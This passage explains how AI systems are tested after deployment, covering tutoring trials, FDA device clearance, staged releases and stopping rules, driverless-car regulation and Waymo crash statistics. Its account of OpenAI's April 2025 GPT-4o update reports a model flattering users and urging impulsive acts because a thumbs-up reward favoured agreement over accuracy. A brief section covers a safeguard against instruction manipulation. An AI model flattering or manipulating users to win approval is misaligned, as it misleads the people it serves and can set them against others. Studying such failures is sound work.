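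The Tennessee trial also shows why investigators keep people in the analysis after they stop using a product. Students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, so if the programme helped, dropping them would have excluded students it had helped and made it look less effective. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept them in, although 40% of the sample were no longer in the sessions by the last term. They also estimated the effect of a full year of participation, which was 0.14 SD. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called this "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The estimate is legitimate for students who take part all year, but a district deciding whether to buy the programme should expect the smaller effect found when students who left are included.

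The Maryland result is harder to interpret. Students whose instructors had the tutor got lower grades and took part much less in online course activities. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend university. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, considers effects this large implausible because so few students used the tutor and about 40% of those who did had only one session. If the tutor had harmed only its users, their grades would have had to fall by nearly 2 SD on average to produce the overall drop of 0.29 SD, enough to move an average student down to about the 3rd percentile.

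The tutor might have affected other students indirectly, for example if instructors changed how they taught. The result could also be due to chance. With 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could make a noticeable difference, and the estimate across all courses was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Instructors also normally grade their own students, and these instructors knew whether they had the tutor. The trial is a reason for the university not to expect better grades from simply making this tutor available. It is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, especially since only two instructors ended the semester with the tutor set to guide students instead of giving them answers.

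The results conflict less than they appear to. In Sierra Leone the teacher made Gemini part of the lesson, whereas students in Tennessee and Maryland had to choose to ask for help, and mostly didn't. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, so the usual lessons may have been easier to improve on. A laboratory test of how well a tutor explains fractions would not measure any of these differences, just as the medical licensing exams didn't measure how people would use a chatbot.

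### How AI medical devices reach the US market

Most medical AI goes on sale without a trial like MASAI. Lunde's *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) had links to registered prospective trials, and only 12 had posted results. Researchers had tested three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026), companies led 32 of the 34 trials, which mostly measured accuracy.

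The usual route to market, the US 510(k) process, makes this possible. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, but doesn't have to show independently that its own device is safe and effective. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. For software that reads scans, the maker can often show this by measuring its accuracy on stored images. Once cleared, the device can serve as a predicate for the next one, so a series of products can reach the market without anyone testing whether patients do better. The FDA demands more evidence for the riskiest devices.

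The 510(k) process makes sense for a product that closely resembles one with a long safety record, since another trial might add little. It makes less sense for AI, because two programs with the same purpose can make mistakes on different patients, and a single program can perform very differently from one hospital to another, as Epic's sepsis model did.

Lunde's count probably misses some evidence. TechTarget reports that the search covered published studies and the trial links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so it could have missed a trial that a university registered after clearance. Academic and non-profit organisations sponsored 83% of the trials in Rokach's much larger collection, which suggests that the two searches found largely different trials. But most of that collection is also at an early stage. Only 30.5% of the trials were randomised, while 38% were testing AI on past data and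 21% were silent evaluations. (Rokach used language models to classify the trials, so these shares are approximate.)

Not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. Evidence of accuracy may be enough for a program that measures the size of a heart chamber more quickly, provided a doctor checks the measurement. A program that decides which scans a second doctor will never see needs stronger evidence, because its mistakes are harder to notice. Lunde proposes that the FDA require makers of all medium- and high-risk AI devices to register prospective trials before clearance, and that insurers link payment to proven benefit. The payment requirement may be easier to apply selectively, since an insurer could ask for evidence on patient outcomes only when a maker claims to improve them.

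### Slow, expensive and soon out of date

MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. An AI developer may replace its model many times in that period. The Maryland trial took only a semester, but GPT-4o was already old when the results came out. Companies and regulators have little reason to pay for a trial of a product that nobody uses any more.

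Randomised trials can be short. MASAI took years because interval cancers take time to appear, but the Sierra Leone trial ran for nine weeks. When Google released a new model six weeks into that trial, the classrooms switched to it, as ordinary users would. The result therefore measures the benefit of having the current version of Gemini in class, and may stay relevant for longer than a result about one model. But it can't show whether the new model was better or worse than the old one. A short trial also can't show whether students remember what they learned.

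Investigators can reduce costs with *pragmatic trials*, which test a product in ordinary practice and use existing records. The Tennessee trial used scores from a test that the district already gave all its students three times a year. Hospital trials could likewise use patient records to count deaths and readmissions.

A *platform trial* goes further by adding and dropping treatments while the trial continues. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way, and within about three months it showed that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. A group of hospitals could test AI in the same way, adding each new model under the same rules. Testing three models in separate trials of the size calculated above would take 64,800 patients. Testing all three at once with a shared comparison group would take 43,200, before any adjustment for making several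 comparisons. Models added later would need comparison patients from the same period, because other aspects of care also change over time.

Running the old and new versions on the same cases, without showing users the outputs, would help show whether an earlier trial's result still applies, but it wouldn't show whether people respond to the two versions differently.

METR's problem of people refusing to work without AI may become more common. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, which would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join and the trial would have less statistical power. Where AI is already standard, it may be more useful to compare two AI systems, or two ways of using one, so that nobody has to work without AI.

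None of these designs can rule out very rare harms. If 10,800 patients use an AI system in a trial and none suffers a particular fatal error, the error could still occur in about one patient in 3,600, by the zero-failure bound. That rate would mean nearly 280 deaths among a million users.

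## Staged release and live trials among the public

Some errors are too rare for a randomised trial to reveal. Developers can find them only in wider use, so it makes sense to widen use gradually. In a staged release, unlike a silent trial, the system's outputs affect people. Each stage has to be small enough to limit the damage from a failure, but large and long enough for the failure to show.

### From employees to everyone

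Software companies often release a new version to their own employees first, then to selected outside users, then to a small random share of traffic, and finally to everyone. A driverless taxi company starts with a trained driver behind the wheel and opens one part of a city before the rest. As a release puts more people at risk, the company should need better evidence to continue, and people outside the product team should have the power to stop the release.

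| Stage | People at risk | Evidence needed to start | Who should be able to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees, who know the system may fail | Laboratory tests and simulation | The team running the system |
| Selected users | Volunteers or partner organisations | A record of internal failures and repairs; a silent trial where possible | The team or the partner, such as a hospital |
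| Small share of traffic, or one area | Ordinary users and people near them | No unexplained serious incident so far; a written stopping rule | A safety lead outside the product team, and any regulator that issues permits |
| General release | Everyone | An incident rate within the agreed limit; a rehearsed way to restore the old version | The same people, with power to withdraw the system |

Outside a few regulated fields, companies choose their own stages and can skip them.

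Employees and volunteers are poor substitutes for the public. They know what the product is for, forgive its mistakes and seldom ask it about medical symptoms such as chest pain. Giving the new version to a random share of users provides a more representative sample, and the company can compare them with people who still have the old version. This comparison, which software companies call an A/B test, is a randomised trial, though often one with a weak endpoint, such as how many people click a thumbs-up button.

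The zero-failure bound can help a company decide how fast to expand. If one stage passes without a serious incident and the next has k times as many sessions, the next stage could have about 3k serious incidents without contradicting the earlier result. A tenfold step therefore risks about 30 incidents, and a doubling about six. Going from 10,000 sessions to 100 million takes four tenfold steps or 14 doublings. Tenfold steps may be fine for a tool that drafts emails, but they are hard to defend for one that recommends medicine doses.

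### How test pilots widen the limits

Flight testers have expanded use in steps for much longer than software companies. *The Right Stuff for AI* draws on O'Connor's experience as a US Air Force flight test engineer. Every aircraft has an envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres within which it can fly safely. Testers first drive a new aircraft along the ground, slowly and then fast. Its first flight is often only a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they have most confidence in the design, and move outwards in small steps. The results set the limits for ordinary pilots.

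Testing an aircraft at gradually higher speeds works because a small increase usually changes its behaviour only slightly, and engineers can use instruments to detect a dangerous trend early. At each speed, for example, they can make the wings vibrate and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If the vibration lasts longer at every step, they can stop before reaching the speed at which it would grow and break the wing.

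A driverless car can follow a similar path, from dry roads to wet ones or from 25 miles per hour to 45. A small step is harder to define for a chatbot, because a slight change of wording can produce a very different reply. O'Connor concedes that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and may keep changing as the system learns. But developers can still rank the consequences of failure without predicting which requests will cause it. A customer service agent could start by reading accounts, then draft refunds for a person to approve, then issue refunds of up to $20 by itself.

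### Setting a stopping rule

Before a stage begins, the company needs to decide what result will end it. Suppose it accepts one incident per 10,000 sessions, such as an agent sending a private file to the wrong person, and the stage lasts 30,000 sessions. At the accepted rate it expects three incidents, but chance will often produce four or five. If incidents are independent, the probability of exactly k of them is

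e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!,

where λ is the expected number. With λ = 3, the probabilities for zero to seven incidents add up to 98.8%. A rule that stops the release at eight incidents therefore has about a 1% chance of stopping a system whose true rate is acceptable. If the true rate is three times as high, λ is 9 and the rule stops the release about 68% of the time.

| Stop at | False alarm at the accepted rate | Chance of catching a doubled rate | Chance of catching a tripled rate |
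|---|---|---|---|
| 6 incidents | 8% | 55% | 88% |
| 8 incidents | 1% | 26% | 68% |
| 10 incidents | 0.1% | 8% | 41% |

Under the middle rule, a system three times as dangerous as agreed has nearly a one in three chance of moving on to the next stage. A false alarm causes a delay and an investigation, so for serious harms the company should probably prefer the limit of six. The company could also run a longer stage. With 100,000 sessions and a limit of 19, the false alarm rate stays below 1% and the chance of catching a tripled rate rises to about 99%. However, 19 people may suffer an incident before the release stops.

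The rule also depends on the company hearing about incidents. If users report only half of them, a tripled rate produces 4.5 reports on average, and the chance of reaching eight falls from 68% to about 9%.

Most teams look at the count while a stage is still running. Comparing the running total with eight does not raise the false alarm rate, because the total never falls, so any total that reaches eight during the stage will still be at least eight at the end. But this rule can be slow. It would not be triggered by seven incidents in the first 10,000 sessions, even though the company expected one. A team might therefore add limits of four incidents after 10,000 sessions and six after 20,000. Each of the three limits has a false alarm rate of 1% to 2%, but an acceptable system now has three chances to fail through bad luck, so the overall rate rises to 3.4%. Adding a new test every day would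 raise it further.

Statisticians correct for repeated looks by raising each limit. Limits of five, seven and nine bring the overall false alarm rate back to just under 1%. They catch a tripled rate 59% of the time, compared with 68% for the single limit of eight, but they catch it sooner. If the rate has tripled, they have a 42% chance of stopping the release by 20,000 sessions, compared with 26% for the single limit.

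### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A stopping rule doesn't help if the company isn't counting the right kind of failure. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

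OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. The company ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, mostly on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

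Some of OpenAI's own experts, who talk to each model before its release, warned that the GPT-4o update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. The company had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experts' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well.

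OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, and the new rewards weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

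The A/B test had a similar flaw. It used approval as a surrogate endpoint for helpfulness, and sycophancy itself raises approval. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from those it wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it.

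Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality block a release, even when A/B results looked good and nobody could measure the problem exactly. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions and sometimes try new models on volunteers first. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, so it also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, over honesty and asking permission, suggests OpenAI kept at least the first promise.

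A slower release would probably have helped too. OpenAI extended the update from its first users to all users in about a day, then needed two more days to recognise the problem. If it had held the update at 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have received it instead of 500 million. The signs might have been harder to detect in a smaller group, but a company looking for sycophancy would still have had millions of conversations to examine.

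### California's permits for driverless vehicles

OpenAI decided by itself when to move to the next stage, but a company that wants to run driverless vehicles in California needs the state's permission. Under rules adopted on April 28, 2026, it must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, which the state had previously barred. According to the law firm Covington, the two phases together require at least 100,000 miles for light vehicles and at least a million for heavy ones, including 200,000 in California.

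These distances are too short to demonstrate safety statistically. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a crash, the zero-failure bound would still allow a rate of 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about 30 times the reported crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. In the first phase, the safety driver will also have prevented some crashes. The mileage requirement is better understood as a minimum amount of experience.

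The main requirement for each applicant is a safety case covering at least 14 areas. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates it and can hire outside experts to help. Before granting a permit for commercial operation, the DMV must give public notice and find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. According to Covington, the rules don't define that phrase. The DMV therefore has broad discretion, and companies can't know in advance what result would be good enough.

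The DMV has also changed the evidence it collects during testing. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning every time someone switched off the self-driving system, even as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because the system has malfunctioned or can't drive reliably. This should be more informative, and precautionary takeovers no longer count against the car, but companies have to judge which takeovers to report.

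The DMV can also scale back a release by limiting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. This lets it respond to a problem without ending the whole service, though it can also revoke the permit. The rules may not last in their present form, since the California Teamsters, a union, has promised legal action and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

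The EU AI Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems before they go on sale. Article 60 requires a plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, duration, location and population, and how the company will monitor it. A test can last up to six months unless the company gets an extension, and the company must be based in the EU or have a legal representative there. Article 61 requires freely given, informed consent from the subjects.

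The European Union widened this regime in July 2026. Article 60 had covered only stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that helps to select job applicants. It now also covers AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to permit real-world tests of AI in another group of products, which includes cars, aircraft and machinery. A state that permits them must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission, and the company must agree a testing plan with the authorities. The framework must include most of Article 60's safeguards, but not the requirement that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Some decisions by these systems, such as one that causes a car to crash, have effects that cannot be reversed.

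Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* dates the wider testing provisions to August 2, 2026. The obligations these tests help companies prepare for take effect later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. By August 2, 2027, every member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Until the obligations apply, a company may have little reason to accept the conditions of a formal test if other laws already allow it to sell the product.

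### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a British sandbox for medical AI. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and involved seven products chosen from 51 applications. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) draws on workshops and the companies' experiments. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves.

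TORTUS, an AI product, turns doctors' consultations into written notes. Its maker tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then silently on real consultations. One removed statements that the model had made up, and it worked in both settings. The other was meant to stop users from manipulating the model's instructions. It greatly reduced content outside the product's purpose in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the system. Even without such attempts, about 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's purpose when no safeguards were active, and about 20% did when they were. Such content matters for regulation because a program that only records what a doctor said needs less evidence than one that suggests a diagnosis.

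The Airlock also raised doubts about human review as a safeguard. TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, and workshop participants warned that people may check a tool less carefully as they come to trust it. A doctor who catches most errors in the first month of a release may miss them in the twelfth, even if the software hasn't changed. A short early stage would then make the doctor and software together look safer than they will be later. The MHRA suggests that companies track how long users spend reviewing each output and how much they edit it. These measures are indirect, since a short review may mean that the note was good.

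Numan, a weight-loss company, had an experience similar to OpenAI's. It presented an AI assistant with several features that each seemed low-risk, such as remembering past conversations and explaining blood test results. Together, these features made workshop participants think of the assistant as a medical device instead of a wellness product. Reviewing each new feature separately would have missed this.

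### When an update needs new tests

Evidence from a staged release may not hold after an update, and updates can be frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Without any retesting, a company could win approval for one product and then sell a different one, but retesting everything after each update would be slow and would delay fixes.

The size of the technical change is a poor guide to how much retesting a version needs. MHRA gives the example of DeepX AI, which helps to assess skin lesions. If its maker stopped requiring a clinician to confirm each result, the model would be the same, but its mistakes would be more likely to reach patients. Retraining a model, however, may make little difference if its purpose and users stay the same and new tests show similar results. California's rules also depend on how a company uses a vehicle.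 Any of seven changes, from a different level of automation to different days of operation, requires a modified permit and more test miles.

The FDA lets makers of medical AI agree on some updates with it in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety and effectiveness. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application. For devices with full premarket approval, Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that even a planned change is exempt from a new application only if the device remains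 safe and effective.

The first version of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans, used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if those are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan allowed the new version's sensitivity (the share of cases it detected) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly ruled out) to be up to 10 percentage points lower than the original's. The new version also had to meet the same minimum standards as the original.

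The new version detected 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for the old one. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher (confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1), and its specificity was 1.4 points higher. It passed, though the data don't show that it is better. Some of the researchers work for the product's maker, but the fixed margin left them little room to choose a convenient standard afterwards. Comparing the update with the version that the FDA authorised also prevents small declines from adding up over many updates. The weak point is the old test set, with scans from 2005 to 2018. If developers keep using the same patients to judge new versions, they may gradually fit the product to those patients.

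Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The study could not identify what was discouraging makers. The EU AI Act normally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it has a similar exception for changes the provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

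A plan of this kind works best for a narrow product with a clear endpoint. One for a chatbot would be harder to write, because the developer would have to list the ways an update might change its behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the change that mattered in its update that month. The plan for the discharge-summary tool that NHS England brought to the Airlock may be a better guide for products based on language models. It covers changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. The team tracks measures such as made-up statements and missing information while the tool is in use, and an update can't go ahead unless it meets set limits on the same measures. Clinicians still have to check the automatic scores.

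### People who never agreed to take part

Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians who cross in front of a self-driving test car have not signed a consent form. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that companies testing these cars on public roads risk the lives of pedestrians and other drivers to collect data for their products. They describe the cars as effectively in "public beta-testing" and cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The company stands to profit, while people who live in the test area bear much of the risk. Medical researchers generally can't expose people to an experiment without their consent merely because it may help others later.

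One argument for allowing these tests is that requiring consent from everyone on a street would amount to a ban, since nobody could obtain it. Society already lets learner drivers practise among people who never agreed to it. The added risk from an early stage can also be small. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, even a car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have only about a 1 in 180 chance of killing someone in 50,000 miles. Delay may also lead to more deaths. If driverless cars could eventually prevent a tenth of American road deaths, each year's delay in reaching that point would mean more than 3,000 additional deaths at the 2013 rate. But nobody knows before the tests whether the cars will prevent any deaths, so this argument supports careful testing more than rapid expansion.

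Neither side's argument justifies putting bystanders at risk to learn something that a simulator or test track could have shown. When a test has to take place on a public road, a public authority can decide on people's behalf, provided it has real power to refuse. California's rules partly meet this standard. They require public notice before commercial operation and proof that the company can pay for injuries. They also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The EU's consent rule applies to people who participate in a test, so it probably doesn't cover a passing cyclist.

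Chatbot companies can ask their users for consent, so they have less excuse for not asking. ChatGPT's users had chosen the product, but in April 2025 OpenAI did not tell them that its behaviour had changed. Testing new versions on volunteers, as OpenAI later proposed, solves the consent problem for users but somewhat weakens the evidence, since volunteers may not behave like everyone else. It also does not obtain consent from the relative or colleague who is affected when a chatbot encourages an angry user to act against them.

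## Measuring systems already in public use

A system in general use produces far more evidence than any trial could. Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But nobody assigned those miles at random, so researchers have to construct a fair comparison afterwards. In such an *observational study*, they count incidents, divide by a measure of exposure, such as miles, and compare the result with a baseline, usually the rate for people doing the same job. Driverless cars are the best example so far because one company publishes its mileage and police have recorded human crashes for decades.

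### Counting, dividing and comparing

Most figures for human drivers come from police reports. People don't report around half of all crashes and a third of those that injure someone, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, have had to report even scrapes.

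The choice of records can therefore affect a measured crash rate more than the driving does. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared human ride-hail drivers, test cars with safety drivers and driverless cars in San Francisco. The groups' rates ranged from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles. IIHS researchers, using police reports, put the human rate in the San Francisco region at 2.4. Anyone who compared the paper's driverless rate with the IIHS human rate would conclude that the driverless cars were dangerous, whatever their real record.

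Crash rates per mile can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. Driverless fleets count their own vehicles, so the human baseline has to count vehicles too. Waymo points out that American summary statistics often count crashes instead. In 2022 there were 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so using the crash total for the human baseline would make a driverless fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

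The baseline also has to cover similar driving. Waymo's cars did not carry passengers on freeways in the period that IIHS studied, so IIHS researchers left out human drivers' freeway crashes and miles. The mileage data don't separate day from night or sober drivers from drunk ones, so the researchers couldn't match those conditions. The human average in these studies includes people who were drunk or looking at a phone. A fleet that beats this average improves on present-day traffic, but it may still be worse than a careful driver.

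*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often mistakenly rank systems using records that regulators collected for another purpose. Companies filing California's old disengagement reports, for example, chose their own test routes, so a low count could reflect good software or easy streets.

### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under a rule called the Standing General Order. The order covers both driverless cars and systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. At first, companies had to report almost any contact, and one report concerns a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

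An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 set a minimum level for reporting property damage, close to the thresholds for police reports. This makes newer records easier to compare with crashes by human drivers, but a drop in reports after that date may reflect the new threshold instead of better driving.

NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, while other companies publish little or none. IIHS's researchers found 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, that were serious enough to compare with police reports, but without adequate mileage data they couldn't tell whether that was a high number for the distance driven.

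### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes how the researchers made the IIHS comparison. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise and General Motors each filed a report on the same crashes. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or took place while a person was driving, and two more that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

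The hardest step was deciding which of the 736 incidents to compare with police reports. The researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, setting aside the cars' expensive sensors and well-known names. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79. They counted all 159, or 22% of the total, which makes the driverless cars look worse in the comparison. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

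Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were serious enough to count. The 736 incidents included 372 with driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate.

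Two checks suggest that the threshold for a reportable crash was sensible. Federal records mention police in 16% of the crashes judged too minor to report, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 68% of those judged clearly reportable. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also had a language model apply a similar written standard, and it classed 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable.

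The mileage figure comes from Waymo, which is a weakness in a study meant to be independent. But an error in it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the two rates would be equal only if the cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
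|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Some of the variation between cities comes from the data on human drivers. Arizona's threshold for police reports is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which probably raises the Phoenix baseline. In the San Francisco region, the official estimate of human mileage rose 29% between 2023 and 2024, and the human crash rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage, though their checks suggested it made little difference to the overall result.

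### Two crashes in Austin

Waymo's cars had driven only 555,000 miles in Austin, too few to show whether the city is an exception. At the human rate of 3.48 crashes per million miles, about 1.9 crashes would be expected over that distance, and Waymo had two. One crash fewer would have made its rate 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher.

The 95% confidence interval for a count of two crashes is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by 1.9, the number expected at the human rate, gives a range for Waymo's true rate in Austin: it could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. The two crashes are also compatible with the cars being as safe there as elsewhere, since a fleet with a rate 68% below the human one would have at least two crashes over this distance about one time in eight.

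Even a crash-free record in Austin could not have shown at the usual 5% level that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, because drivers with the average human crash rate would have had an e^(−1.93), or about 15%, chance of covering the same distance without a crash. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles there, 38 times as far, and Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human baseline.

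### Waymo's own analyses

Waymo's researchers have published several comparisons with human drivers as the fleet has grown. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles, 82% below the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Waymo's vehicles had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it considers the mileage too small. The total is slightly below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated even a fleet with no deaths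 would need for such a result.

For San Francisco, Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS baseline from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. The same adjustment would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which are dense districts that tend to have more crashes.

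Waymo's adjustment for location makes sense, since its taxis spend much of their time on busy streets. But the more adjustments a company makes, the more chances it has to choose ones that favour its product. Leaving out the correction for unreported crashes would reduce Waymo's overall advantage from 82% to 74%. Using the IIHS baseline in San Francisco would reduce its advantage there from 90% to about 47%. The second comparison is harsh on Waymo, because Waymo counts every alleged injury and IIHS didn't, but its cars still perform better than the baseline. Waymo also publishes the data behind its figures, so outsiders can try other assumptions.

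Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret because they have nobody inside to be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes IIHS examined were empty. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driver crashes involved an injury. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off also fell by 82%.

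Teoh and colleagues raise the broader concern that robotaxis could add traffic. If a fleet's injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, it would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, the taxi replaces no driving, and every mile adds some risk.

### Insurance claims and types of crash

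Insurance claims provide a check independent of police reports and NHTSA's records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by Di Lillo and colleagues, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

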